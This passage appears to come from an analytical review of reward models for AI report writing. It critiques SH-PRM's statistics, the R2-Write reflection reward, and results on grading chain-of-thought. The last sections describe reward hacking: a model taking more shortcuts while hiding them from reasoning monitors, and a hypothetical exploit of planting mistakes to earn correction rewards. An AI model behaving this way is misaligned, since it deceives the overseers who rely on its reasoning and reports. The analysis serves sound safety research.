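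As a check, a second judge, a Qwen model, scored the reports by the three versions of Qwen3-8B. It ranked them in the same order, with 33.95 for the untrained model, 35.01 for the whole-document reward and 36.20 for SH-PRM. SH-PRM's lead over the whole-document reward shrank from 2.2 points to 1.2, and its lead over the untrained model shrank from 6.1 to 2.3.

Even these smaller leads are doubtful. SH-PRM's overall score is 2.25 points above the untrained model's, but none of its four component scores is more than 0.82 points higher. An average shouldn't differ by more than its most different component. If the component scores are right, the second judge found almost no difference between the models.

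Human readers provide a more independent test. Three annotators each ranked the three reports on all 100 tasks, without knowing which model had written which. The published mean ranks (1 is best) are 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.41 for the whole-document reward and 2.72 for the untrained model. These can't all be right, because they add up to 6.97, and the mean ranks of three reports ranked without ties must add up to 6.

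The paper's pairwise results suggest what happened. SH-PRM beat the whole-document version in 56% of comparisons and the untrained model in 60%, and the whole-document version beat the untrained model in 56%. A model's mean rank is one plus its chances of losing to each of the others:

| Model | Calculation | Implied mean rank | Published mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SH-PRM | 1 + 0.44 + 0.40 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
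| Whole-document reward | 1 + 0.56 + 0.44 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Untrained | 1 + 0.60 + 0.56 | 2.16 | 2.72 |

People probably preferred SH-PRM's reports, but by much less than the published ranks suggest. If all 300 rankings were independent, the 95% interval for the 56% would be about 50% to 62%. Since three people ranked each set of reports, the true interval is probably wider and may include an even split.

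### What a short horizon leaves out

Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument is that a whole-document reward mixes each section's score with everyone else's. The reward that section $t$ receives can be split into three parts:

$$R = r_t + \sum_{k<t} r_k + \sum_{k>t} r_k$$

They call the two sums interference. In a report of five sections whose scores vary equally and independently, each section accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the total. SH-PRM removes both sums and keeps $r_t$.

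Removing the first sum is harmless because a section can't affect the sections before it, but it can affect the ones after it. Suppose a generator has two ways to open a four-section report. The first opening scores 4.2 but uses up the best material, so the other three sections score 3.5 each. The second scores 4.0 and sets up the later sections well, so they also score 4.0 each. The totals are 14.7 and 16.0, yet SH-PRM would favour the first opening. A common remedy in reinforcement learning is to drop only the earlier rewards. The experiments don't include this version, though it would show whether the later rewards are mostly noise or contain something useful.

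The coherence mark doesn't solve the problem, because the judge compares a section only with the text before it. If the introduction says the report will compare three cities and no later section does, the judge may mark down a later section, but the introduction keeps its reward. The outline helps a little by showing the generator what comes later.

Training also differs from use because the earlier sections in each training example come from a reference text, whereas in a real report the generator has to continue from its own. It is therefore never trained to recover from a weak opening or correct a figure it got wrong two sections earlier.

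### Rewarding the reasoning behind a text

SH-PRM's judge reads only the text meant for the reader. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before that text, and a developer can score the trace instead. The distinction hardly arose in early work on mathematics, because the worked solution was both the reasoning and the text, but a report is a separate document from the reasoning trace.

In *R2-Write* (April 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues investigated why reasoning helps so little with writing. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 20.9% to 67.3%, but its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8. In the reasoning traces, they found that models planned their writing but rarely checked or revised a draft.

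They therefore created examples of revision. One model wrote a draft, a judge criticised it, and the writer restated the criticism as its own thoughts before revising. The team kept a revision only if its score improved. After training Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 such traces, they used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first, $R_a$, is 1 if a judge prefers the final text to a good reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The second, $R_p$, concerns the reflections in the trace. A reflection earns +1 if it meets all three of these conditions and −1 otherwise:

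- It identifies a real problem.
- It proposes a change that fits the rubric for the task.
- The final text makes that change.

$R_p$ is the average over all reflections, so a trace in which three out of four succeed gets 0.5. The total is

$$R = \begin{cases}\alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } R_a = 0\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A model can't earn anything for good reflections if the final text loses to the reference. But the formula has a strange side effect. If every reflection fails and the text ties with the reference, the total is negative for any $\alpha$ below two-thirds, so the generator would have done better to write something worse and lose.

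| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | Report quality | Reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.84 | 5.98 | not reported |
| Imitating the revision traces | 80.71 | 7.19 | 0.586 |
| Then rewarding the final text | 82.22 | 7.46 | 0.660 |
| Then rewarding the text and reflections | 83.80 | 7.80 | 0.805 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Rewarding reflections added 1.6 points on WritingBench and shortened the traces by about 20%, but it made almost no difference on a translation test. The large rise in the reflection score is unsurprising, because that score uses the same three conditions as the reward.

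### When scoring the reasoning hides shortcuts

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates rewards that depend on the final output from rewards that depend on the reasoning text. SH-PRM uses only the first kind. *R2-Write* uses both, although its third condition ties the reasoning to the output.

Google estimated the effect of the second kind from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

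If the 26% is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took about four times as many silent ones at the end as at the start. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

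OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally scored the reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of several released models during training. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. OpenAI still aims to avoid such scoring, because a model may learn to write misleading reasoning to satisfy the reward.

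*R2-Write* rewards the model for admitting a fault and fixing it, whereas the pressure in Google's run led the model to mention its shortcuts less. The obvious way to exploit the *R2-Write* reward would be to put easy mistakes in a draft and then correct them. A model that did this often would probably write longer traces, so the shorter traces are a good sign, but Liu and colleagues didn't design their tests to detect it.

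A generator can also learn to exploit a judge that reads only the finished report, for instance by adding lists or sounding more confident than the evidence allows. A person or a claim checker can still compare any false figure in that report with the sources, whereas a shortcut that the model has learned not to mention may leave no trace in its reasoning.
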